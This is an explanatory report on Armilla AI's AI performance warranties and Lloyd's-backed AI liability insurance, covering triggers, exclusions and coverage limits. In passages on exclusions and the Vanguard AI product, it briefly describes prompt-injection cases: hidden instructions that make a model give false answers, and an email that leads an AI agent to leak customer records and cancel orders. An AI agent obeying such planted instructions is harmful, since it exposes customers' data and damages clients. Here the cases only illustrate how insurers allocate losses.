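# Armilla AI: warranties and Lloyd's-backed liability insurance as a way to govern AI

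## 2020 to 2024: from testing AI systems to insuring them

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that arranges insurance against the failures of AI systems. It began by testing those systems for other firms. In 2023 it started to back its test results with a performance warranty, which pays the customer if an AI system does not perform as promised on stated measures. In April 2025 it added liability insurance, which pays legal costs and damages when a third party claims that the insured harmed it. Armilla decides which AI systems are worth insuring, and insurers cover the losses on both products. The liability policy comes from insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many separate insurers. Armilla and others also argue that such insurance pushes firms toward better AI practice, though Armilla itself was small, with 12 staff when Hemmadi (2024) profiled it in *Armilla AI hires TD executive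 as it chases insurance business*.

### The testing company

Armilla AI's *About Armilla* and BetaKit's *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla AI, launches firewall solution for LLMs* both date the company to 2020. It did not launch publicly until October 2021, with $1.5 million in funding, so some accounts begin with the launch.

Accounts differ on who founded Armilla. When the company launched, iNFOnews named Karthik Ramakrishnan, Dan Adamson and Rahm Hafiz as co-founders. *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), a business-school teaching case from the Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management, credits Ramakrishnan alone. The earlier account is better supported. Armilla's launch announcement called Adamson "CEO and co-founder", and Hemmadi still described Hafiz as a co-founder in 2024. The teaching case probably omits Adamson and Hafiz because, by then, Ramakrishnan was chief executive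 and the other two had taken posts at a spun-off company.

The three first sold software for checking machine-learning models. In its launch announcement, Armilla AI said the platform ran more than 50 automated tests, covering accuracy, robustness (whether a model holds up when its inputs change), fairness between groups of people, and drift in the data over time. Ramakrishnan said the tests had caught hidden bias in data that counted against new immigrants in credit decisions, and faulty models that charged single women more for home insurance. Both examples come from the company, which did not name the clients. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, was an early investor.

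Armilla says it went on to complete more than 500 evaluations in regulated industries, and it presents them as the experience that lets it price AI risk. *About Armilla* doesn't break the number down by year, type of system or result. An insurer could learn a good deal from 500 evaluations about how AI systems fail under test, but much less about how often those failures lead to claims or how large the claims are.

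Even with a test report, the buyer of an AI system bears the whole loss if the system fails. The buyer might hope its existing insurance would cover it.

### Silent AI cover and the cyber precedent

Often nobody knows whether an older policy would cover an AI failure, because its wording neither includes nor excludes one. This possible cover is called silent AI cover. A law-firm blog post, Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), finds it across professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' policies. If an accountancy firm uses a language model to draft tax advice and the advice is wrong, a client may sue. The firm may hold an errors and omissions policy (insurance against claims that a firm's service or technology was faulty) that doesn't mention AI. The firm will argue that the policy covers bad advice regardless of who or what drafted it.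 The insurer may reply that it priced the policy for accountants' mistakes. They find out who is right only after the loss, possibly in court.

Insurers compare this with cyber risk, where they faced a similar problem. Whether older property and liability policies covered computer attacks depended on accidents of wording, and insurers took large losses on cyber risks they had never meant to cover, as the law firm Browne Jacobson recounts in *Silent AI*. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 exposed the problem across the market at once. On 4 July 2019, Lloyd's issued a bulletin, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), which required every policy to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. A policy that did neither counted as "non-affirmative", and the insurer had to fix it. The rule applied to property policies from 1 January 2020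 and to other classes in stages, the last of them in July 2021, according to a presentation that Lloyd's (2022) gave to a US Treasury advisory committee. Cyber insurance has since become a market of its own, with more than $15 billion a year in premiums.

The equivalent for AI is affirmative cover, insurance that names AI failures as covered. Armilla sells this cover, and its *Silent AI Is Out, Affirmative Coverage Is In* (2025) made the comparison with cyber insurance a month before the company's liability policy went on sale. The comparison serves Armilla's commercial interest, but many people with no AI policy to sell also make it.

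It is less clear how far the comparison holds. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) points out that a ransomware attack is a distinct event, which an insurer can define and exclude, while an AI system's output becomes part of the insured's own conduct, such as the advice it gives or the candidates it rejects. One company's AI tools could therefore lead to claims under its errors and omissions, employment, directors' and general liability policies, and no single exclusion clause would apply to all of them.

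Some US insurers have tried AI exclusions. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, says the market was already moving away from silent cover ahead of the 2026 renewals, with insurers narrowing AI protection separately in each kind of policy. Insurance Insider's sources reported that insurers had filed exclusions with regulators but seldom used them, partly because they were competing for business and didn't want to offer less cover. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to add it to a policy but doesn't require it to, which may explain some of the difference between the two accounts. In London, the Lloyd's Market Association had drafted no such exclusions by June 2026 and was waiting for insurers to ask for them.

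Sources also disagree about how the losses would arrive. Regulation Tomorrow cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's view that dependence on a few model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, makes it more likely that many policyholders will suffer losses at once because their systems share an underlying model. The people Insurance Insider spoke to expected separate claims to build up slowly, with no equivalent of NotPetya. Data on AI claims has barely begun to appear, so neither view has much evidence behind it. The question matters a great deal for a company like Armilla because an insurer can spread losses from independent failures across its customers, but not losses from a failure they all share.

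### Two promises, two kinds of loss

Armilla's two products pay for different things. If a hospital licenses software to read scans on the vendor's promise of 95% accuracy, and the software is only 85% accurate in use, a performance warranty of the kind Armilla first sold refunds the hospital's licence fee. Nobody has to sue or be injured, because the trigger (the event that must occur before a policy pays) is the shortfall in accuracy.

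If the software misses a tumour and the patient sues the hospital, liability insurance would pay for the hospital's lawyers and any damages, up to the policy's limits. A claim by someone outside the contract triggers this cover, and the bill could be many times the licence fee.

Armilla's publicity has sometimes blurred the difference between its warranty and liability insurance. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline did not offer. BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* reports Ramakrishnan's claim that Armilla's warranty would have covered the error if the airline had used a model under warranty. The same article describes the payment as a refund of the licence fee. On those terms, Air Canada might have recovered what it paid for the chatbot.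 Liability insurance is meant to cover the money it owed the customer and the cost of fighting the case, and Armilla did not launch its liability policy for another 14 months.

Neither product fits a third kind of loss well. Hemmadi gives the example of a lender that makes bad loans because its language model misreads figures in financial documents. According to Hemmadi, Armilla's technology can estimate how likely the mistake is and what premium to charge for it. But the lender itself bears the losses. A refund of the licence fee would cover only a small part of them, and a liability policy would not pay unless someone else brought a claim.

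### One premium and one claim at Lloyd's

Lloyd's is a market whose members are the insurers, most of them backed by large insurance groups. Members join together in syndicates, which supply capacity, the amount of loss that insurers have agreed to bear for a product. A syndicate is not a legal entity, as Lloyd's explains in *Understanding our marketplace*, so its members are the ones obliged to pay. A managing agent chooses the risks for them. This company employs the underwriters and earns fees and a share of the profits, according to HMRC's *LLM1090*, a page of the British tax authority's manual on Lloyd's.

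A managing agent can in turn authorize an outside firm, known as a coverholder, to issue policies on a syndicate's behalf, within limits set by a document called a binding authority. In *Coverholders*, Lloyd's treats the term as another name for a managing general agent, or MGA, a firm that designs, sells and underwrites policies on behalf of insurers, who carry the losses. The arrangement is common well beyond Lloyd's. MGAs brought in $90.4 billion of US premiums in 2024, according to a figure from the rating agency Morningstar DBRS that Bolivar cites in *MGA boom raises operational and credit exposure for US fronting insurers*.

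In a hypothetical case, a software vendor sells clinics a chatbot that books appointments, and it wants liability cover. Its broker takes the request to Armilla. Armilla does the underwriting, which means it examines the chatbot and decides whether to insure it, at what price and on what conditions. If the risk falls within the binding authority, Armilla can issue the policy without asking the syndicates about this vendor.

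Suppose the premium is $100,000 and two syndicates back the binding authority, with shares of 60% and 40%. The broker deducts a fee, the coverholder ordinarily keeps a commission, and the syndicates split the rest. Each syndicate holds its part in a premium trust fund and pays claims and expenses from it. Its members can take no profit from the fund until they have provided for what they may owe.

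Some months later, the chatbot tells a patient with chest pains to wait three weeks, and the patient sues the vendor. Either Armilla or the managing agent's staff handles the claim, depending on how much the binding authority delegates. The handler checks the trigger, then the aggregate limit (the most the policy pays for all claims in its period), then any sublimit (a lower cap for one kind of loss). If the covered bill is $1 million, one syndicate's members pay $600,000 and the other's pay $400,000.

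The trust funds are the first source of that money. The second is capital that each member has deposited at Lloyd's, which covers only that member's own share. The third is a central fund, which the Council of Lloyd's may draw on if a member runs out. At the end of 2025 the three sources held about £95.3 billion, £31.1 billion and £3.2 billion respectively across the whole market, according to Lloyd's *Capital structure*. Armilla's customers therefore have little reason to worry that a small Toronto company could not pay. The more serious worry is whether the policy's wording covers the loss.

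Armilla chooses the risks, and the members bear the losses. Under the law, as HMRC's *LLM1100* sets out, the coverholder acts for the managing agent, not the policyholder. Armilla need not lose any capital when it chooses badly, but a run of bad choices could lose it the binding authority, and with it the product. That gives Armilla a reason to choose carefully, though the consequences may be slow to arrive because liability claims can surface years after an insurer writes the policy.

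### Into the market, 2023 and 2024

Armilla entered Lloyd's through the Lloyd's Lab, an accelerator for new insurance ideas. On 28 March 2023, Lloyd's (2023) announced the 13 firms it had picked from more than 200 applicants for a ten-week programme starting on 24 April. According to its Lloyd's alumni profile, *Armilla AI*, the company designed both the warranty and the liability product at the Lab and secured further capacity from syndicates. It was not yet an MGA, and an earlier version of the profile lists that status as "planned".

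Armilla closed a seed round in December 2023 and announced it on 15 February 2024. Mistral Venture Partners, an Ottawa fund unrelated to the French AI developer, led the round. BetaKit reports the amount as US$4.5 million, or C$6 million, while the law firm Torys, in *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding* (2024), gives C$4.5 million. Armilla's announcement gave the amount in dollars without specifying the currency, so Torys most likely read it as Canadian. A similar mistake seems to explain why BetaKit reported US$7 million raised to date in February but C$7 million in April. The April figure is close to the roughly US$5.5 million that Ramakrishnan gave Hemmadi in October.

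In April 2024 Armilla split off its security business, which built tools to stop language models from giving false or harmful answers, as a separate company called AutoAlign. In *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla, launches AI security platform Sidecar*, Adamson told VentureBeat that there was "an inherent conflict" in protecting AI systems and then insuring them. An insurer that had also secured a model would be judging its own work when it set the premium. But Adamson became AutoAlign's interim chief executive and was also to keep working at Armilla. Armilla kept its assessment business. In October 2024, Hemmadi reported that AI vendors were still sending it products in the hope of a stamp of approval, and that companies buying those products could buy its warranty.

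Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder the same year. Both Armilla and Lloyd's describe it as the first coverholder devoted solely to AI liability. Coverholder status is not rare, as Lloyd's had 3,464 approved coverholders at the end of 2022, according to its guide *How the market works*. An applicant needs two sponsors, a Lloyd's broker and a managing agent, and must submit a business plan, financial information and evidence that it can run the operation. Approval is therefore evidence that the firm is sound as a business, but the published requirements do not include a check on whether its tests of AI systems predict losses.

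One of the sponsors was Chaucer, a London insurance group. Chaucer (2025) says its relationship with Armilla began at the Lloyd's Lab and that it supported the coverholder application, having already worked with Armilla on the warranty. Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re also invested in the seed round, so both firms were part-owners of Armilla while backing its warranty. According to the seed announcement by Armilla AI (2024), the insurers, not Armilla, were responsible for fulfilling the warranty, so they stood to lose money if Armilla's assessments were poor. That is some evidence that they took the assessments seriously. Their public praise for Armilla is weaker evidence, because they also stood to gain from its growth. Swiss Re, the third insurer behind the warranty at that point, is not among the investors Armilla named.

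## 2023 to 2025: the warranty on AI performance

Armilla launched its performance warranty, Armilla Guaranteed, on 28 September 2023 with backing from Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. Armilla (2023) said that an AI vendor would submit its model for assessment and, if the model passed, could display a badge called Armilla Verified. If a model with the badge then missed its targets, the warranty would refund the buyer's licence fee.

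### From the test to the payment

Armilla said in 2023 that an assessment took "just a few hours". Armilla tests the model and also looks at things that are harder to measure, such as how the vendor manages its data. According to Armilla's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*, the vendor then gets an internal report that suggests fixes and a public one to show clients. Armilla issues a warranty only after a successful evaluation, so a vendor whose model fails must improve it to get one.

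The warranty's appendix lists the measures the model has to meet. BUDDI AI, an early customer whose software assigns billing codes to patient charts, promised hospitals that it would code more than 70% of charts each month automatically, at 95% accuracy. For a hospital with 1,000 charts a month, the software would have to code more than 700, and about 35 of those could be wrong without breaking the promise. The definition of accuracy also matters, because a chart can carry several codes. If BUDDI counts accuracy by code, many more than 35 charts could contain a mistake. A measure can also be a business result. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that reduces escalations by 20%.

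Once the model is in use, the buyer has to notice the shortfall. One80 Intermediaries, a US insurance wholesaler that offered the warranty to brokers, describes the claims process in its *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The buyer notifies the vendor, which has a period specified in the appendix to fix the fault. If the fault remains, the buyer files a claim with Armilla. The claim must include the dates of the failure and of the repair period, the data needed to reproduce the fault, the results the buyer expected, and access to the version of the model in production. Armilla checks all this and pays the buyer directly, within an unspecified "reasonable period".

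One80 calls this a "parametric payout", meaning that the payment depends on a measurement and the buyer doesn't have to prove that the errors cost it any money. The buyer does need good records, because a hospital can't show that accuracy has fallen to 85% unless somebody has compared the software's output with the right answers. If the vendor hosts the software, the hospital also needs the vendor's help to give Armilla access to the right version. Armilla decides whether the model has failed, and it is also the company that originally passed the model.

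### The 2024 sample terms

One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) gives prices and limits, with a warning that they could change. The table combines them with the caps in the brokers' guide and applies both to a model that costs a customer $200,000 a year.

| Term | June 2024 sample | For a $200,000 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Insured party | The buyer of the model | The buyer |
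| Period | One year, renewable | One year |
| Limit | Annual cost of the model, up to $1 million per contract | $200,000 |
| Deductible | None | $0 |
| Premium | 3% to 5% of the subscription | $6,000 to $10,000 |
| Assessment fee | $10,000 to $20,000, once per model | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| Cap per model | $3 million | 15 customers |
| Cap per client | $3 million | 15 such subscriptions |

Before expenses, the insurer breaks even on a $6,000 premium if 3% of contract-years, or about one in 33, end in a full refund of the $200,000 fee. On a $10,000 premium, it breaks even at 5%, or one in 20. Commission and claims-handling costs lower these rates somewhat. The warranty follows a payout schedule, which may allow partial refunds. If the average payout were half the fee, the break-even rates would double.

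Nobody outside Armilla and its insurers can check whether those rates are realistic. Armilla has named a handful of warranty customers since 2023 and doesn't mention a payout in its accounts of them.

For a vendor with one customer, the assessment costs more than the premium. Together they cost $16,000 to $30,000 in the first year, or 8% to 15% of the subscription. The warranty is much better value for a vendor that sells the same model many times, because the vendor can spread the cost of the assessment over more customers. With 15 customers, the assessment adds about $670 to $1,330 each.

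Those are also the vendors that expose the insurer to correlated losses, because one fault could affect every customer at once. Fifteen customers at $200,000 each reach the $3 million cap for one model. Together they pay $90,000 to $150,000 a year in premiums. If a fault in the model led to a full refund for all of them, it would cost the insurer 20 to 33 years of those premiums. The cap limits the loss to that amount, but it also prevents Armilla from giving a sixteenth customer the same warranty.

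US law is one likely reason for tying the limit to the fee. A company needs a licence to sell insurance, but a guarantee may be exempt if it is incidental to the company's main business and covers risks within the company's control. The test varies by state, and the lawyers Selarnick and Hoffnagle describe AI guarantees as a legal gray area in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (2025). They advise companies to keep the limit close to the price of the product and to include the cost of the guarantee in that price. The 2024 terms already had a limit of that size, but they included a separate premium.

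Another clause may serve the same legal purpose. Armilla promises that the vendor's services will perform in line with the agreed measures, but it also states that it is "only warranting" the accuracy of its own verification, which is a different promise. Suppose Armilla correctly measures a model at 95% accuracy, but the model is only 85% accurate in use. The buyer would cite the first promise, and Armilla could reply that its test result was accurate. The buyer probably has the better argument, because the claims procedure calls for evidence about the model's performance, not about errors in Armilla's report. Still, a careful buyer would want the contract to make clear which promise applies.

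### What the exclusions leave with the buyer

The 2024 terms exclude failures that occur when a customer uses the model with data that is "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading" compared with the data Armilla evaluated. If a hospital replaces its scanners and its diagnostic software does worse on the new images, Armilla could argue that they are misleading compared with the test images. The hospital could answer that its images are fine and the software is at fault. The software's decline is an example of model drift, in which a system performs worse as its inputs or use change. Drift is a common way for AI systems to get worse after a successful test, so a broad reading of the exclusion would remove much of the warranty's value.

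The warranty also excludes changes by the vendor that alter the model's performance relative to Armilla's report. A customer that uses hosted software may have no say over an update, and may not know about it until the results get worse. It would then have to rely on its contract with the vendor. Repairs count as changes too, so if a vendor fixes one fault after a complaint and makes the model worse on another measure, Armilla could refuse a claim about the second. Selarnick and Hoffnagle recommend that a warranty specify whether retraining resets the cover, but One80's summaries contain no such rule. The summaries also don't cover the case where a vendor's product runs on another company's language model, which that company may update without asking the vendor.

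The warranty also excludes failures caused by a cyberattack or an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately feeds a model inputs that make it go wrong. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document so that a language model reading it gives false answers. One80 warns in its guide that traditional cyber policies don't fully address adversarial attacks either. A buyer with both a warranty and a cyber policy could therefore receive no payout from either one.

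Armilla may have relaxed this exclusion for some customers since then. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a language-model provider that used the warranty to support a bank assistant's resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its rules). Armilla does not name the provider or give the terms.

The 2024 terms exclude several other losses, including those from outages, regulatory action and use of the model outside its intended purpose. They also exclude faults in steps before or after the model that the vendor's agreement doesn't cover. For example, if the hospital's own software crops a scan badly before the model processes it, the hospital has no claim.

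### The tests of Private AI and Accend

Armilla has published short accounts of some of its assessments. One of them, *Private AI’s PII Redaction Model* (2024), covers Private AI's software for finding and removing personal information, such as names and social security numbers, from documents. The main measure was the percentage of personal details that the model missed. Armilla also measured precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal information, and recall, the share of personal information that the model finds. It then changed the letter case of the text and added misspellings and errors typical of scanning software. To test for bias, it compared results on names associated with different demographic groups.

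The test data came from Private AI, Armilla and outside sources. This makes the result more credible, since a vendor that supplies all the data can choose examples its model handles well. Armilla reported that the model exceeded its targets in every relevant scenario, but it published neither the targets nor the scores. If files contain 10,000 personal details, a model that misses 0.5% leaves 50 exposed, and one that misses 5% leaves 500. Either could pass, depending on the target. Armilla also wrote that performance fell in proportion to the damage done to the text, and took this as a sign of exceptional resilience, though a proportional fall can still be steep.

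Accend's system uses a language model to rate the risk of businesses that want to become customers of banks and financial technology firms. Armilla's *Accend’s Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) covers the system's risk scores and the industry it assigns to each business. Armilla tested the system with altered and incomplete inputs. It also ran the system repeatedly, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and found slight variation in the classifications. Armilla called the accuracy high without giving a figure, and did not disclose whose data it had used.

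A customer of Private AI or Accend may well see the targets, because the warranty has to specify them. Other people can't tell from these accounts how demanding the tests were, but they can get some idea of why vendors wanted them. Accend's co-founder, Joseph Zhou, said that a large financial technology firm had required an independent audit from bidders, and that other auditors could not add a warranty. Private AI's chief executive, Patricia Thaine, said the warranty had helped the company sell to large enterprises. Armilla chose and published both testimonials, but they support the modest claim that some vendors submit to testing because it helps them win customers.

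### MKIII, from refunds to losses

The warranty for MKIII goes well beyond a refund. MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, sells credit unions and community banks a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. In November, Armilla (2025) announced that it had tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness. If the model's accuracy falls below thresholds Armilla has verified, the warranty pays compensation for "verified losses". Armilla published neither the thresholds nor the limit on compensation. The model draws on more than 5 million past loan records, and Armilla did not disclose whether it tested the model on other loans.

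According to Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, Armilla's chief executive, Ramakrishnan, told the Financial Times that the insurance pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted because of "excess errors" in the model. It does not pay for defaults caused by interest rates, the wider economy or new regulation.

Suppose a credit union uses the model to lend $20 million, the model predicts $400,000 in losses from defaults, and actual losses are $700,000. Investigators attribute $200,000 of the excess to the model's errors and $100,000 to a rise in unemployment. The insurance would pay $200,000, if the limit allowed it. A refund of a $50,000 licence fee would be smaller but easier to claim, because the credit union would only have to show that accuracy was below the threshold.

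Dividing the excess between the model and the economy could be very hard. When unemployment rises, people who looked like safe borrowers on past data start to default, which could be called either a bad prediction or an economic shock. Munich Re's *aiSure™*, a page on the German reinsurer's own AI cover, lists data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes of loss that its policy for MKIII covers. A recession would shift borrower behavior a great deal. The published descriptions are therefore least clear about a recession, when many lenders would probably claim at once.

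According to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, MKIII insured its warranty "through Armilla's CLIP". The page doesn't define CLIP, but in insurance it stands for contractual liability insurance policy, which reimburses a company for what it has to pay under its own contracts. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, describes a car dealer that spends $2,000 on an engine repair under a service contract and recovers that amount from its insurer.

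Under the 2024 terms, Armilla made its promise directly to the buyer. With a CLIP, MKIII makes the promise to the lender, and the insurer reimburses MKIII. This could matter to a credit union if MKIII went out of business. Some contracts include a "cut-through" clause, which lets the customer claim from the insurer when the company that made the promise can't pay, but Armilla's descriptions of the MKIII warranty don't mention one.

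Munich Re's part in the arrangement is easy to miss in Armilla's announcement, which names Chaucer, Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Axis Capital as Armilla's backers. Munich Re's *Case Study*, dated August 2025, had already described MKIII's model as insured by a company in the Munich Re group, without mentioning Armilla. Mixides (2026) also described it this way in *Munich Re and Swiss Re back Instnt and MKIII’s new fully-indemnified lending*. According to Lucas, Munich Re covers the model's errors directly, while Armilla evaluated the model and helped obtain cover from Greenlight Re and others.

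Most likely, either MKIII has more than one policy or several insurers share the risk, but none of the insurers has published how they divide the losses. MKIII told the Financial Times that its lenders had paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. Armilla's 2024 terms allowed only $3 million for one model, which would explain the need for several insurers. Armilla can take credit for only part of the cover, since Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 and had its own policy for MKIII.

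## 2025 and 2026: the Lloyd's liability policy and its reach

The liability policy pays legal costs and damages when third parties bring claims against companies that build or use AI systems. Chaucer announced it on 22 April 2025, eight days before Armilla did. Several Lloyd's insurers bear the losses, and Chaucer leads the binding authority under which Armilla issues the policy. At first only US companies could buy it, but it applied worldwide, so a Texas software firm could in principle claim on it if a customer in Germany sued.

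Chaucer listed three causes of loss that the policy covers: hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift, and other "mechanical failures". Armilla (2025) described the trigger as "broadly affirmative" and included an AI system's failure to perform as intended. The first press coverage described a narrower policy than a buyer might infer from that wording, one that would not pay for every costly chatbot mistake.

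### A fall from 95% to 85%

The policy would cover an AI tool's mistake only if the insurer judged that the tool had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla republished. Armilla's example was a chatbot that gives correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% later.

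If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, its errors over 100,000 answers would rise from 5,000 to 15,000. Suppose one wrong answer in 5,000 leads to a lawsuit. The chatbot's owner would face one lawsuit while the chatbot worked as expected, and would have to pay for it without Armilla's help. After the decline, the owner would face three. The policy's trigger would then be met, but Armilla's public descriptions contain no rule for whether it would pay for all three lawsuits or only the two extra ones. Nobody could tell which two were extra, since the less accurate chatbot would still make the mistakes it made before.

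Insurers have a reason to exclude expected errors. An owner that accepts 5,000 errors knows some will cost money, and insuring a near-certain cost mostly means paying it in advance, plus the insurer's expenses. But one of those errors could also lead to a very large claim, which is the kind of loss people buy liability insurance for. An accountant's errors and omissions policy can pay for a single mistake even if the accountant makes no more mistakes than other accountants.

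The result also depends on the period over which the insurer measures accuracy. If the chatbot's accuracy is 85% for one month and 95% for the other eleven, with the same number of answers each month, the annual average is still about 94%. A serious failure in a monthly test would therefore barely show in an annual one. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* interprets the trigger as a broad decline over time and concludes that the policy is unlikely to cover single incidents.

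A tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot falsely promised a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the text on its web pages. One false answer was enough for liability, however accurate the chatbot was on other questions.

Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered the cost of the discount if Air Canada's chatbot had performed worse than expected. If the airline had expected 95% accuracy and was still getting it, the false promise would have been one of the expected errors, and the airline would have paid for it. Even a repeated fault might not have triggered the policy. If 200 out of 100,000 questions concerned bereavement fares and the chatbot got them all wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage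 points. A separate accuracy target for questions about fares would catch the problem, but someone would have to foresee the need for one before the loss.

### Six kinds of loss

On 21 January 2026, Armilla (2026) announced that it had expanded the policy and would offer limits of up to $25 million per organization. It listed six kinds of loss:

- **Model error:** a third party loses money because of hallucinations, inaccuracies, drift or "measurable underperformance".
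- **Model output:** the system defames someone, reveals a trade secret or breaches confidentiality.
- **Agent failures:** an AI agent, which takes actions as well as producing text, makes a wrong decision, misuses a tool or fails to escalate a problem properly.
- **Privacy and data leakage:** the system discloses private information in its outputs, without a break-in by a hacker.
- **Property damage:** an AI system damages a third party's property.
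- **Regulatory violations:** the company faces an investigation under a law such as the EU AI Act or the Colorado AI Act. The policy pays defence costs and those fines that the law allows an insurer to cover.

None of the six mentions bodily injury. If a hospital's software misses a tumour and the patient sues, the injury to the patient is the main loss. Armilla said the policy now included "traditional General Liability coverages", which ordinarily include bodily injury, so the hospital may well have cover, but it would still need to check the contract.

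Armilla calls this an "all-risks" policy. The term usually means that a policy covers every cause of loss it doesn't exclude, so the policy's value depends largely on its exclusions. Armilla's public descriptions of the policy don't list them.

### Whether the trigger changed

Some losses on the January list don't fit a trigger based on accuracy. If a chatbot libels one person, its accuracy on other subjects makes no difference to the harm. The description of model error also lists hallucinations and inaccuracies alongside measurable underperformance, which suggests that any of them could trigger coverage.

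By November 2026 Armilla was describing the same cover in two ways. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* defines model error as a third party's financial loss from errors, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations. Its *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* ties the loss to "underperformance" and gives errors and hallucinations as examples. The two descriptions agree if a single hallucination counts as underperformance, but conflict if underperformance still means a fall below the expected level.

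Armilla also gives three scenarios in *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. In one, a procurement firm's policy lists a "Model Metric" for the accuracy of its AI agent's orders. The agent falls below the metric and places orders with the wrong suppliers, and the policy applies when clients claim their extra costs. This trigger is close to the one the Financial Times described.

Neither of the other two scenarios includes a metric. In one, a lender's model misclassifies loan applicants after its input data shifts, and a partner bank claims for its losses. In the other, a retailer's chatbot starts quoting a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer, and customers bring a class action. The insurance covers the settlement and agreed defence costs, above the deductible and up to the limit.

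The retailer's case looks a lot like Air Canada's, and the policy pays. But the retailer's chatbot "starts" making the false promise, and enough customers hear it to bring a class action, so its performance has clearly worsened. The scenario doesn't show whether the policy would pay if a stable chatbot misled one customer once.

Most likely, a Model Metric is optional, and a policy without one uses a looser test of whether the system performed as intended. That would be a real improvement for buyers over the trigger reported in 2025. But the trigger may always have been this flexible, and the Financial Times may have reported only the version with a metric, since Armilla's launch announcement already referred to systems that don't "perform as intended".

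The policy wording would settle this if it defines underperformance and specifies who sets the expected level and over what period the insurer measures performance. Armilla's website can't settle it, because its disclaimer says the descriptions there don't amend or supplement any actual policy. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises AI vendors to ask their broker whether their current policy defines how to decide that AI caused a loss, or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim arrives. Buyers could ask Armilla the same question about underperformance.

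### Vanguard AI

A second boundary separates AI failures from cyberattacks. In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology errors and omissions cover with Armilla's AI liability policy. Chaucer's part is the primary cover for data breaches, ransomware, outages and faulty technology services. Armilla's part covers losses from an AI system's outputs or actions "where no cyber event has occurred". The limits are separate, at $25 million or more per organization for AI and $10 million for cyber, so a large AI claim doesn't use up the money available for a cyberattack.

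Some incidents involve both the cyber cover and the AI policy. An attacker might hide instructions in an email to a company's AI agent, which then sends out customer records and cancels a client's orders. Suppose the leaked records cost $2 million and the cancelled orders cost the client $1 million. Under Vanguard AI, the insurers divide mixed losses by type of harm, using rules agreed in advance, so they would probably assign the $2 million to the cyber cover and the $1 million to the AI policy. But the attack was arguably a cyber event, and on a strict reading the AI policy doesn't cover losses that follow one. The allocation rules presumably deal with this, but neither company has published them.

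The arrangement should reduce arguments between insurers, because Chaucer both provides the cyber cover and leads the group behind the AI policy. It also suits Chaucer, whose head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, said the aim was to keep new exposures from distorting types of insurance never "designed or priced to absorb" them.

### Limits, buyers and claims

By November 2026, according to Armilla AI, the policy would pay up to $25 million in aggregate for each insured company and up to $5 million for each model. A company with one chatbot could therefore get at most $5 million of cover, and only a company with at least five models could use the full $25 million. Armilla doesn't publicly define "model" for this purpose. If a fault in one language model affects five products that a company runs on it, the limit could be $5 million or $25 million, depending on the definition.

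Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex back the policy, and licensed brokers sell it in the United States and Canada. Lloyd's lists Armilla's service area as "Global", which may refer to where claims can arise. Armilla advertises no brokers in Britain or the European Union, so its cover for fines under the EU AI Act is mainly useful to North American companies that do business in Europe.

In the United States, the insurers provide the policy as surplus lines cover, meaning they generally aren't licensed in the buyer's state. Surplus lines are a common way to insure unusual risks, but buyers get fewer of the protections in state insurance law.

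Outsiders can't tell whether Armilla's liability policy has ten customers or several hundred, because the company has published no figures for its customers, premiums or claims. Its page on the policy has testimonials from Private AI, which bought a warranty; TELUS, which commissioned an evaluation; and Chaucer, one of the insurers. None is from a company that identifies itself as a liability policyholder. Some companies may prefer to keep their insurance private, partly because a known limit can encourage people to sue for more.

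Armilla doesn't publish a list of excluded sectors. In January 2026 it named healthcare as a priority, along with finance, human resources, telecommunications, retail, professional services and customer support. *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* omits healthcare from its sector list, but *Protecting AI Pioneers* marks it as covered. The omission could be a website oversight or a sign that the insurers have become more cautious about medical claims.

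### The alternatives for a buyer

If a company doesn't buy a separate AI policy, its existing insurance may cover very little of its AI-related losses. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might have a $25,000 sublimit for AI. Such a policy would pay only $25,000 of a $1 million claim caused by a faulty AI system. Lockton offers Armilla's products, so Gill had a reason to choose a striking example, but the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, also found that insurers typically attach sublimits or conditions when they add AI cover to older policies.

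Other insurers have gone further and written AI exclusions. In January 2026 ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. As Fenwick explains, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. US insurers that use ISO's forms can choose whether to adopt it.

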